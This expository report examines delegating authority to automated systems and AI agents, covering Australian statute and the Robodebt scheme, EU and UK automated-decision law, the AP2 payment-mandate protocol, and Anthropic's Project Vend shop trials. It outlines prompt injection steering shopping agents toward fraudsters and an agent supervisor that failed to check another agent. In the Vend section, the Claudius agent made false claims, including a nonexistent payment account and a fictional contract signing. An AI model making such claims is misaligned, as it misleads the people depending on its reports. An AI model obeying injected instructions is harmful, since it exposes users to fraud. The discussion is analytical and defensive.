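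Section 6A lends authority more strongly than anything in contract law. A supplier that wants payment for 200 kettles still has to show that the order came from the shop. Section 6A treats every decision the program will make as the Secretary's in advance. If the program stops someone's benefit, the Secretary has stopped it, even if the Secretary never hears of the case. The section requires control over the program, but it does not require anyone to look at a particular decision.

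Parliament added section 6A in 2001, and similar provisions have spread since. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, in areas such as migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Most of the systems are simple, such as a program that calculates a payment rate from a formula in the legislation. But section 6A refers only to "computer programs", which on its face covers language models too.

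To explain the case for these provisions, the paper draws on a 2004 report by the Administrative Review Council, which found that staff are likely to make errors when legislation is complex and often amended, particularly if they are overworked, poorly trained or soon to leave. A well-designed program can apply the same rule to everyone and answer almost at once. But a programmer may misread the law and build the mistake into every case. A program may also apply fixed criteria where the law requires judgement, and officials who stop making decisions can lose the skill.

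Section 6A lets a program make only decisions that the Secretary may make, so it gives the Secretary no new powers. If social security law doesn't allow the Secretary to calculate a debt in a certain way, a program can't lawfully do so either.

### The Pintarich letter

Where no such statute applies, a computer-generated letter that no official has read may not contain a decision. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. A tax officer spoke to both men, typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and did not read the finished letter before the system sent it.

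According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. He had paid about A$318,000 less than his account showed he owed, but he had reason to think the debt was settled. In May 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already decided the matter in 2014 and could not decide it again.

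In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one. All three agreed that, on its natural reading, the letter settled the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision generally has two elements:

1. Someone reaches a conclusion through a mental process.
2. Someone expresses that conclusion in an outward act that makes it final.

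The letter met the second element, but the first was missing because the officer had never considered whether to cancel the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel it, and he couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often.

Duncan Kerr, the dissenting judge, thought the majority's definition might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. In his view, a court should ask whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown a letter by pointing to a difference between what its officer thought and what its system printed. He also noted that the bank had lent money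 relying on the letter. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

Pintarich might have done better under contract law, but his lawyers raised it only on appeal, which the court held was too late. A shop owner normally has to pay for the kettles her agent orders even if she never reads the order, yet the tax office wasn't bound by its own letter because its officer hadn't read it. The majority's rule therefore does little to make officials check what goes out in their names, and it leaves the risk with the person who receives the letter.

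The ruling limits the authority an AI system can borrow. A system that writes letters for a tax office could produce one that looks exactly like a decision, and the office could later say that nobody had made a decision. A provision like section 6A stops the office from relying on that argument for decisions made by the programs it covers. The official power that software can exercise therefore depends on which statutes contain such provisions, and Australian ministers have been adding them one act at a time.

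### Robodebt

Section 6A was in force throughout the period in which Australia's social security department ran the Robodebt scheme. The Department of Human Services devised the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11. The social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and a pilot began that year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

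The scheme relied on income averaging. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Spread evenly over 26 fortnights, that comes to A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits. The program calculates a debt, although she received the right amount. Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly varies, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

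Before the scheme, staff had examined such mismatches by hand. The online version of September 2016 left it to recipients to explain them, sometimes by finding payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't, the system could use the average instead. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the department took people out of the process so that it could begin as many cases in a week as it usually did in a year. As Christmas 2016 approached, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. If a careful check takes an official two hours, checking that many cases would require more than a thousand full-time staff.

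Nobody hired them because the scheme was supposed to save money. The expected savings were A$1.7 billion over five years, according to *Robodebt* by the Australian Greens, a political party that opposed the scheme. It ran until November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a higher count of more than 500,000 victims in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

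The commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. Section 6A did not make this lawful, because the Secretary had no power to raise debts on this basis in person either. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a passage in which the commission named the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm.

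An official who applied the same averaging rule by hand would have produced the same unlawful debt, only more slowly. But an official who had to telephone the woman in the example would probably have learned about the job she lost. The software had no way to get that information. The commission described it as a set of rigid business rules that would stay in place until a person changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The slower pace of manual work was also a safeguard, because a department that starts 20,000 cases a year has months to notice a pattern of complaints before the damage reaches the scale it reached here.

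### Who answered for Robodebt

The government bore the financial cost. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) recounts that it reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and that it settled a class action in 2020. Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and prime minister by 2020, apologised that June. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

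Holding individuals to account took longer. A sealed chapter of the commission's report recommended referring people for civil and criminal prosecution. The commission sent parts of the report to the federal police, the new anti-corruption commission, the public service commission and a law society, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023), but did not release the names. In September 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

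A weakness of statutes like section 6A is that they assign each decision to an office, in this case the Secretary, and the person who held it when the program went wrong may have retired by the time anyone works out what happened. One of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was that Parliament make clear that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads, and allow disciplinary findings against officials who have left.

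Robodebt is mixed evidence for the erosion claim. The department delegated far more and checked far less, and for about four years the constraint on it went mostly unenforced. But the department had no rival threatening to take its work. Ministers wanted savings, and automation removed the main obstacle, which was staff time. Checks can therefore collapse without competition. The courts and the inquiry also acted as checks eventually, although too late for many people.

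The commission recommended changes to the budget process as well as the software. It wanted every new policy proposal to state whether carrying it out lawfully would require a change in the law, and to include any legal advice on the point. It also recommended a body to audit automated decision systems and a consistent legal framework under which departments would publish their business rules. Progress has been slow. The government consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026, three years after the commission's report, Pollock reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) that ministers had made developing one a priority. The existing provisions continue to operate.

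### Europe's right to a human decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The shop's refusal to refund a toaster would probably not be significant enough to qualify. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* contrasts the EU rule with Australia's voluntary ethics principles, which were the nearest thing the country had to a general framework.

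The right in Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Companies therefore have considerable room to delegate decisions to automated systems, but they must show that an exception applies.

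A company could try to avoid the article by having software produce a number and an employee announce the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency how it had arrived at her score, it explained the general method but kept the factors and their weights secret.

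SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since the lenders decided whom to lend to. According to the German court, however, a poor score led lenders to refuse credit in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would have to give the applicant an explanation, because the agency would say that it hadn't decided and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked. The German court still had to consider whether national law provided a valid exception.

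The ruling makes an employee's final approval of an AI agent's work less important. Suppose a bank has an agent that assesses loan applications and an employee who sends the replies. If she follows the agent nearly every time, a court may find that the decision was made when the agent produced its assessment. The court set no threshold for "strongly", and the rate of agreement isn't enough to settle the question, because an employee who agrees with a score 98 times out of 100 may be copying it, or the score may be right 98 times.

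### What meaningful human involvement requires

Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot escape article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown their part to be much more than symbolic.

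These tests have several requirements, and an employer can meet some of them easily. It can give a reviewer formal authority by adding a line to her job description. Competence takes training, and considering all the data takes time, which the software was supposed to save. A reviewer who decides 300 cases a day by clicking a button for each has authority and perhaps competence, but she doesn't have time to consider much of the data.

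The Attorney-General's Department in Australia lists a wide range of ways to combine a person and a program in making decisions. At one end, a computer retrieves records and an official analyses them and decides. Further along, the computer recommends a decision and the official signs it without significant analysis of their own. The department describes this as a process that still involves a human, but under the European guidance it would look like a nominal approval. In another example, an official enters data, the computer fills in a decision letter and the official reviews it. Pintarich's case was similar, except that the officer skipped the review.

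Even under a demanding legal test, a court has trouble establishing what a reviewer was thinking. It can examine her workload, her training and how often she overrules the system, usually after someone has complained. But the law can decide who has to prove what happened in the review. Uber lost because it could not show what its reviewers had done, which gives other employers a reason to keep records and perhaps to give reviewers enough time to review decisions properly.

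### Looser rules in Britain and Brussels, a ban in California

Britain kept article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote it and dropped the general restriction for most personal data. A company may now let software alone make significant decisions about people, provided it tells them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

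The act also puts the test for human involvement into statute. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The act therefore permits more delegation, but if an employer's staff merely rubber-stamp a decision, it still counts as automated and the safeguards still apply.

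Those safeguards mostly apply after a decision has been made, and the person affected has to invoke them. The Attorney-General's Department observes that considerable harm can occur before complaints and court cases stop an unlawful system. Under Robodebt, many of the people who received notices did not know they had grounds to object. A right to human intervention also protects people less if the company keeps too few reviewers to handle the requests.

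British ministers presented the legislation as good for growth, estimating that it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That estimate covered the whole bill, including measures on digital identity and data sharing, so it is weak evidence of what automated decisions alone would contribute.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Lawyers had disagreed about whether automating a decision could be "necessary" under the exception for contracts if a human could make the decision just as well. The proposal would let a company rely on the exception even in that case. A bank, for example, could automate loan decisions without first showing that its staff couldn't handle them. The Commission justified the package as a way to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. The proposal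 will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

These changes suggest that legislatures could weaken the limits on automated decisions. If lawmakers worried about foreign competitors relax a rule, a bank can automate its loan decisions without breaking it. The evidence so far supports only part of this. Britain and the EU both gave competitiveness as one reason for their changes, and both changes permit more delegation. But neither abolishes the right to have a person look at the result, and the British definition, if courts apply it strictly, makes it harder to present an unexamined decision as a human one.

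California has moved the other way, and in September 2026 it banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar rule in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would burden even businesses that used innocuous tools. California adopted the ban even though many of the companies that build AI systems are based there and an argument from competitiveness would have had a sympathetic audience. The ban's effect will depend on what "alone" means. If a manager can take a dismissal outside the ban by clicking to approve it, employers will have little trouble complying. If courts ask what the manager knew and whether she could have refused, they will face the same questions as the Amsterdam court.

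### Votes that only a person can cast

Some decisions stay with people because the law restricts who may hold the position responsible for them. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. Australia requires directors to be people aged at least 18. Britain allows one company to be a director of another but requires at least one human on every board. Software can't be a director under any of these rules, so a board that wants to follow an AI system's advice needs people to vote to do so.

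A director who always votes as the system recommends may not be meeting her legal duties, as an Australian case about ordinary delegation suggests. In 2011 the Federal Court ruled on the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, who had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on managers and outside auditors who were well qualified to prepare the accounts. The court held that each director still had to read and understand the accounts, and that all of them had breached their duty of care. A director who relied on software instead would probably have no better defence.

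Courts apply the rule to directors only when someone sues, usually after a loss. If the system's advice is good, a board could approve it for years without reading it, and no court would get the chance to object. But each director knows she could lose money and her career over one bad vote, so she has a stronger reason to read the papers than most employees have when they approve a refund.

The requirement also depends on a company's legal form. An American LLC, the form that Bayern's scheme uses, does not need a board, so a founder who wants a program to make all her company's decisions would have reason to choose an LLC over a corporation.

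## How a payment mandate carries a person's authority to an agent

A statute can treat every decision a program makes as an official's decision, but a shop that receives an online order has to work out on the spot whose order it is. The easiest arrangement is for the agent to use the person's own login, because the shop then sees a customer it already knows and the customer has nothing to set up.

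Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop shares her supplier login with her purchasing agent, and someone uses it to order 2,000 kettles. The supplier can't tell whether she, her agent or a thief placed the order, and she can't lock the agent out without changing her own password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, argues that agents' actions often can't be told apart from their users' and that this leaves gaps in accountability.

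Companies have much the same problem. When several programs share an API key (a password for software), even the company that owns them may be unable to tell which one acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations used shared API keys for their agents and only 21.9% treated agents as separate identities.

### One token that names two parties

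The alternative is on-behalf-of delegation. After a user logs in, a service normally gives her software an access token, a string of characters that the software sends with each request in place of her password. An ordinary token names only the user, but an on-behalf-of token also names the agent, in a separate field called the actor claim. When the kettle order arrives, the supplier can see from the token that the shop's owner holds the account and her purchasing agent is using it.

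She can then cancel the agent's token and keep her own login. The supplier can limit agents more strictly than people or refuse agents, as Amazon wanted to be able to do with Perplexity's assistant. An agent's developer may therefore have a commercial reason not to identify it.

Earlier in 2025, South and colleagues had proposed a fuller version called authenticated delegation, which adds credentials for agents to existing login standards. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes such proposals as linking users, agents and permission scopes. It contrasts the coarse permissions in common industry standards with newer methods that tie authority to particular operations. A coarse permission may let an agent place orders without limiting what it orders or how much it spends.

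Tokens also work less well when one agent passes a task to another. If the owner's agent may spend £500 and asks a second agent to find packaging, the second should be able to spend £500 at most. Each step should narrow the authority. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens, handles a single step well, but no standard for verifying a longer chain has been deployed. Agents that click through websites on a screen are even harder to control because, as South points out, they bypass the interfaces where services check tokens.

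### The Agent Payments Protocol

A payment mandate records the terms of a purchase as well as the names of the parties. The best-documented system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Its first version had three kinds of record, called intent, cart and payment mandates. An intent mandate set the conditions under which an agent could buy something while the user was away. A cart mandate recorded the user's approval of an exact basket and price. A payment mandate showed the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

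AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate in version 0.2. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either kind can be open, meaning it sets limits in advance, or closed, meaning it approves one final purchase.

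Google released this version in April 2026 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* adds that the transfer helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group on payments, while members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a related group on how users delegate actions to agents. The card networks are therefore helping to write the terms on which they recognize agents, and an agent needs that recognition to pay by card.

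Each party signs with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The customer approves the terms on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a wallet app, which shows them to her and then signs for her. The payment mandate goes to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the card details or a substitute for them.

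| Mandate | Who signs if the customer is present | Who signs if she is away | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Nobody (not needed) | The customer | The shop |
| Open payment | Nobody (not needed) | The customer | The credential provider, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed checkout | The customer | The agent | The shop |
| Closed payment | The customer | The agent | The credential provider, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |

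When the customer is away, the agent's signature on a closed mandate has authority only because the customer's open mandate contains the agent's public key. Someone who steals the open mandate can't use it without the agent's secret key.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or message and a language model follows them. It therefore treats every language model involved as a potential attacker. The trusted surface and every check of a mandate must run on ordinary, predictable code. If the limit is $200, that code rejects a $205 purchase regardless of what an agent says to justify it.

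### Buying a pair of shoes

The protocol's documentation includes a sample purchase of gold trainers for $199 under a limit of $200. With a second shop and a Friday deadline added, it would go like this:

1. On Monday a customer asks her agent to buy one pair of the trainers, women's size 9, from either of two shops, for at most $200 by Friday evening.
2. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate with the shoe, the quantity and the two shops, and an open payment mandate with the $200 limit and the same shops. Both contain the agent's public key and expire on Friday evening.
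3. Her wallet app displays the terms. She approves them with a fingerprint, the app signs both mandates, and she gets on with her week.
4. On Wednesday one shop cuts its price from $230 to $199. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed record of the checkout, including the shoe, the price and a 30-day returns policy.
5. The agent writes a closed payment mandate for $199 and signs it with its own key. The mandate includes a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the record.
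6. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, the shop, the expiry time and the amount, then issues a payment token for this purchase only.
7. The shop receives the token and both checkout mandates. It compares the hash with its own record and checks the shoe and quantity against the terms the customer signed.
8. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes $199. The processor signs a receipt for the payment and the shop signs one for the order.

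If the shop adds $8 for delivery, the payment comes to $207 and the credential provider must refuse it. A hidden instruction on a website might lead the agent to try to pay a fraudster, but the fraudster isn't on the list of shops. The agent can't buy the shoes on Saturday at any price.

The agent discloses only the terms that each party needs to check. The shop on Wednesday sees its own name on the list, but not its rival's. The $200 limit is in the payment mandate, so if a separate processor handles payments, the shop doesn't need to learn how much more the customer would have paid.

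If the customer is present on Wednesday, she sees the final basket and signs both closed mandates herself. According to the documentation, an ordinary online checkout would often do the same job. If she is absent, the shop can still bring her in by returning an error that sends the agent back to her for approval. It might do this if it isn't sure it can supply what she wants.

Shoes with a product number suit this system well. The only limits that version 0.2 defines for checkout mandates are a list of permitted shops and a list of acceptable items with quantities. The documentation also gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A program can easily check the price, but someone would have to turn "close" into a list of seats or define a new rule that a program can evaluate. A shop that doesn't recognize a rule must treat the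 purchase as failing. The signed mandate may therefore cover less than the person asked for, leaving the agent to decide the rest.

### When permitted purchases add up

An agent can also keep every purchase within a limit and still spend far more in total than the person intended. Some employees split a £900 order in two because anything over £500 needs a manager's approval. An agent may split orders in the same way without trying to evade the limit.

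By default, an open mandate in AP2 can be used for one purchase. The agent must not present it again unless it receives a signed rejection of the earlier attempt. This rule relies partly on the agent's own software, because credential providers are allowed but not required to reject overlapping requests.

A customer who wants repeat purchases can add a recurrence rule, but the rule may allow more spending than the customer intends. Suppose the shop's owner lets her agent make one payment a day of up to £500. She intends to spend about £3,000 a month, but the agent can spend £15,000 over 30 days without breaking a rule.

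AP2 has a separate budget rule that limits total spending under a mandate. Before each payment, the checker adds the new amount to everything already spent under the mandate and refuses the payment if the total is over the budget. With a budget of £3,000, six orders of £450 bring the total to £2,700. A seventh would take it to £3,150, so the checker refuses it, even though £450 is below the daily limit.

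The owner still has to choose her settings carefully. The budget rule has an amount and a currency but no period, so a monthly allowance requires a new mandate each month. Two mandates with budgets of £3,000 each allow £6,000 of spending in total. The item rule limits the number of goods in a single basket, so an agent on a recurring mandate could stay within budget and still order more kettles every week than the shop can sell.

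Somebody also has to keep a running total of the spending. If the mandate allows two cards from different providers, each provider may see only the spending on its own card. EMVCo, the body that manages the technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework in September 2026 that addresses this problem. EMVCo says recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may require a shared record that several participants can read and update. It proposes "Intent Services", which participants could use before, during and after a payment to register and retrieve what the customer authorised. The framework was open for comment until 30 September, so it is some way from being a standard that banks have to follow.

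Even a shared total can fail to enforce a spending limit if two requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent £2,700 of £3,000 and submits two £200 orders at once. Each check reads £2,700, calculates £2,900 and approves the order, and the total becomes £3,100. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the money as part of the check, so that only £100 is left when the second request is checked. They work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but the problem is familiar in computing. Zhou and Zhang describe another mechanism that tracks an agent's history and budget, and note that its guarantee assumes the system admits requests one at a time.

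### What the signatures prove

The purchase records show that someone with access to the customer's key approved certain limits, that nobody has changed those limits since, and that the agent named in them made a purchase within them. This is much better evidence than a log entry showing that her account bought some shoes.

The records can't show that she read the limits. The agent drafts the mandates and may misunderstand her, writing size 8 when she asked for size 9. The wallet app will accurately display size 8. If she approves it without looking, her approval is nominal, but her signature is as valid as if she had read every line.

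They also can't show that the agent chose well. If the other approved shop was selling the same trainers for $170, the agent may have missed the offer, or a message on the more expensive shop's page may have manipulated the agent. Either way, the purchase would pass every check. AP2 relies on the limits to contain the damage. The customer can't lose more than $200, and at worst she has overpaid for shoes she asked for. This is less reassuring for a business with a budget of £3,000 a month and a long list of acceptable products.

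A mandate also does not show who built the agent, what instructions its developer gave it, or whether the developer earns a commission from one of the shops. AP2 is designed to constrain agents without needing to trust them, and shops and wallets can decide for themselves whether to deal only with agents they know.

In one arrangement AP2 allows, the customer doesn't have a signing key. The company that provides the agent displays the terms in its own app, obtains her approval and signs with the company's key. This is easier to set up because she doesn't need a separate wallet or credential, but the signature proves only that the provider vouches for her consent. The protocol requires the provider to keep the key out of the agent's reach, and the shop and bank have to trust that it has done so. If Christina Lee is right that developers partly direct their agents, a company with its own interest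 in the sale is certifying that the customer wanted it.

### What the card networks add

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to identify shopping agents. An agent in Visa's programme adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, and the shop checks the signature against a public key. This helps the shop distinguish agents that Visa has approved from other programs that visit its site, including scrapers and bots that test stolen card numbers. AP2 leaves this identification to other systems. But Visa's approval of an agent doesn't show the shop that this customer set a limit of $200.

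Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and gave it to the FIDO Alliance at the same time as AP2. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates consent and delegation among the parties, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves what the user approved. Verifiable Intent links a person to a key, often through her phone's security, and records the limits she sets in a form that a shop, network or bank can check without relying on the agent company's logs. It can also work with protocols other than AP2. Mastercard's separate Agent Pay programme handles the payment itself, using tokens in place of card numbers.

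American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence in October 2026. The customer approves her instructions, and the system turns them into an identifier and a token. The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential whose scope depends on what she approved. As The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains, the main difference from current systems is that the card issuer learns of the instructions before the agent tries to buy anything. An issuer that knows the customer approved a purchase of shoes has a better chance of noticing that a $199 request for gift cards is wrong.

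These schemes overlap, and a shop may have to support several. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, since there probably won't be a single winner. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working to make their schemes compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). EMVCo may later add common ways to identify an agent and to mark a payment as coming from one.

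### Who pays for a mistake

The AP2 specification is meant to provide evidence that helps card networks decide who is liable under their own rules. It does not assign liability itself or define a process for resolving disputes.

If the customer complains about the shoes, the network can collect the mandates and receipts. It recalculates the hashes to confirm that they all refer to the same purchase, then compares the terms she signed with what the shop sold. If the shop charged $250, the records show that a check failed or was skipped, and the parties responsible for it have to explain why. If the agent wrote the wrong size and she approved it, the records support the shop's case. In both cases, who bears the loss depends on the network's rules and the law.

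Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. That may be true, but ordinary contract law already covers many liability questions, and a signed mandate would be strong evidence of whose order it was. The mandate also helps the buyer, because it shows her spending limit to a company that can stop the payment.

American Express has gone further. In April 2026, it promised that eligible customers will "in the future" be protected from charges that result from an agent's mistake. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) lists several conditions. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions, and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible. Claims may fail if the instructions were subjective, and the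 company gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

That exclusion is understandable, because nobody can prove whether a pair of shoes is really nice. But people hire an assistant partly to make this kind of judgement for them. A customer who delegates only the checkable part of a purchase is well protected but still does most of the choosing herself. If she also delegates the judgement, she takes on most of the risk that the agent chooses badly.

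### Willingness to let agents pay

The FIDO Alliance cites analysts who estimate that purchases through agents could reach $5 trillion a year worldwide by 2030, though forecasts like this are weak evidence of what people will do. ABC Money reports that in an August survey by the payments company NMI, 58% of respondents worried that an agent could buy the wrong item and 60% worried about overspending.

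That survey measures attitudes, not purchases. The systems are at different stages. American Express said in October that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations yet. AP2's code samples simulate payment companies so that developers can try the protocol without moving real money, and its documentation still describes truly delegated purchases as a near-future development.

### Cheaper lending, with better records

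Signed mandates would clearly help the owner whose account ordered 2,000 kettles. She could see which agent placed the order and which limits she had approved, and the supplier couldn't secretly change the record afterwards.

Withdrawing authority is hard because a digital signature stays valid after the signer changes her mind. If the customer decides on Tuesday that she doesn't want the shoes, she can cancel the task in her agent's app. But AP2's own checks don't include asking her whether the mandate still stands, so an agent that ignored the cancellation could still buy them on Wednesday. The protocol limits this risk mainly by keeping mandates short. It recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task, and the mandates in its sample purchase last an hour. If a mandate lasts longer, she may have to ask her bank to block the card. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems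 that track withdrawn permissions across several agents. This is harder because one agent may keep working after the agent that gave it the task has changed its plans.

An open mandate makes it very easy to lend authority. If the owner of the shop whose agent places 400 orders a week spends 30 seconds approving each final basket, she needs three hours and 20 minutes a week. With an open mandate she approves once. South warns that people who face thousands of requests will approve them by reflex, so one careful decision about limits could be better than 400 careless approvals. But the paper also notes that permission in advance conflicts with the security principle that software should have only the access it needs. An agent with a flexible job needs broad permission before anyone knows what it will do, and the owner has an incentive to set the limits high enough that the agent never has to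 ask her.

A program compares all 400 orders with the limits, whereas a person might get bored and miss some. For prices, payees and dates, this is probably a better check than most people would do, but nobody asks whether the shop needs the kettles. On the erosion claim's two questions, mandates make it easier to delegate more, and they replace some human checking with automatic checks that are more reliable but narrower.

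Competition could loosen or tighten the limits in mandates. A shop that often asks absent customers to confirm a purchase may lose sales to one that doesn't, which would favour broad mandates and few interruptions. A card issuer that covers agents' mistakes has reason to prefer narrow mandates. American Express plans to cover such mistakes only when a registered agent has sent it verifiable instructions, so its customers would have a financial reason to set precise limits. Wallet companies and card networks could show which pressure is stronger by publishing figures on how typical limits and the length of mandates change, and how often customers sign the final basket themselves.

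## Field trials in which agents traded or ran shops under someone else's name

A payment mandate covers a purchase, but running a shop also takes premises, suppliers, staff and someone to handle problems with orders. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have let AI agents try running shops with real money. Anthropic develops the Claude models. Andon Labs, a startup founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, tests how AI systems behave when they run businesses.

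### A small shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the companies' first trial, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. An agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

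Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and charged the shop by the hour. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, so no outside supplier had to decide whether to deal with an AI shopkeeper.

Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, it replied that it would keep the request in mind, although six cans cost $15 online. It sold tungsten cubes, which employees had started ordering as a joke, for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into handing out discount codes. One of them questioned offering a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would scrap the codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also claimed to have signed its contract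 with Andon Labs in person, at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*.

The second phase, covered in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic gave it no way to pay, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything. Money-losing weeks became rare. One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

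Anthropic also tried having one agent supervise another, which would be a cheap substitute for human checking if it worked. It gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and so having many of the same weaknesses.

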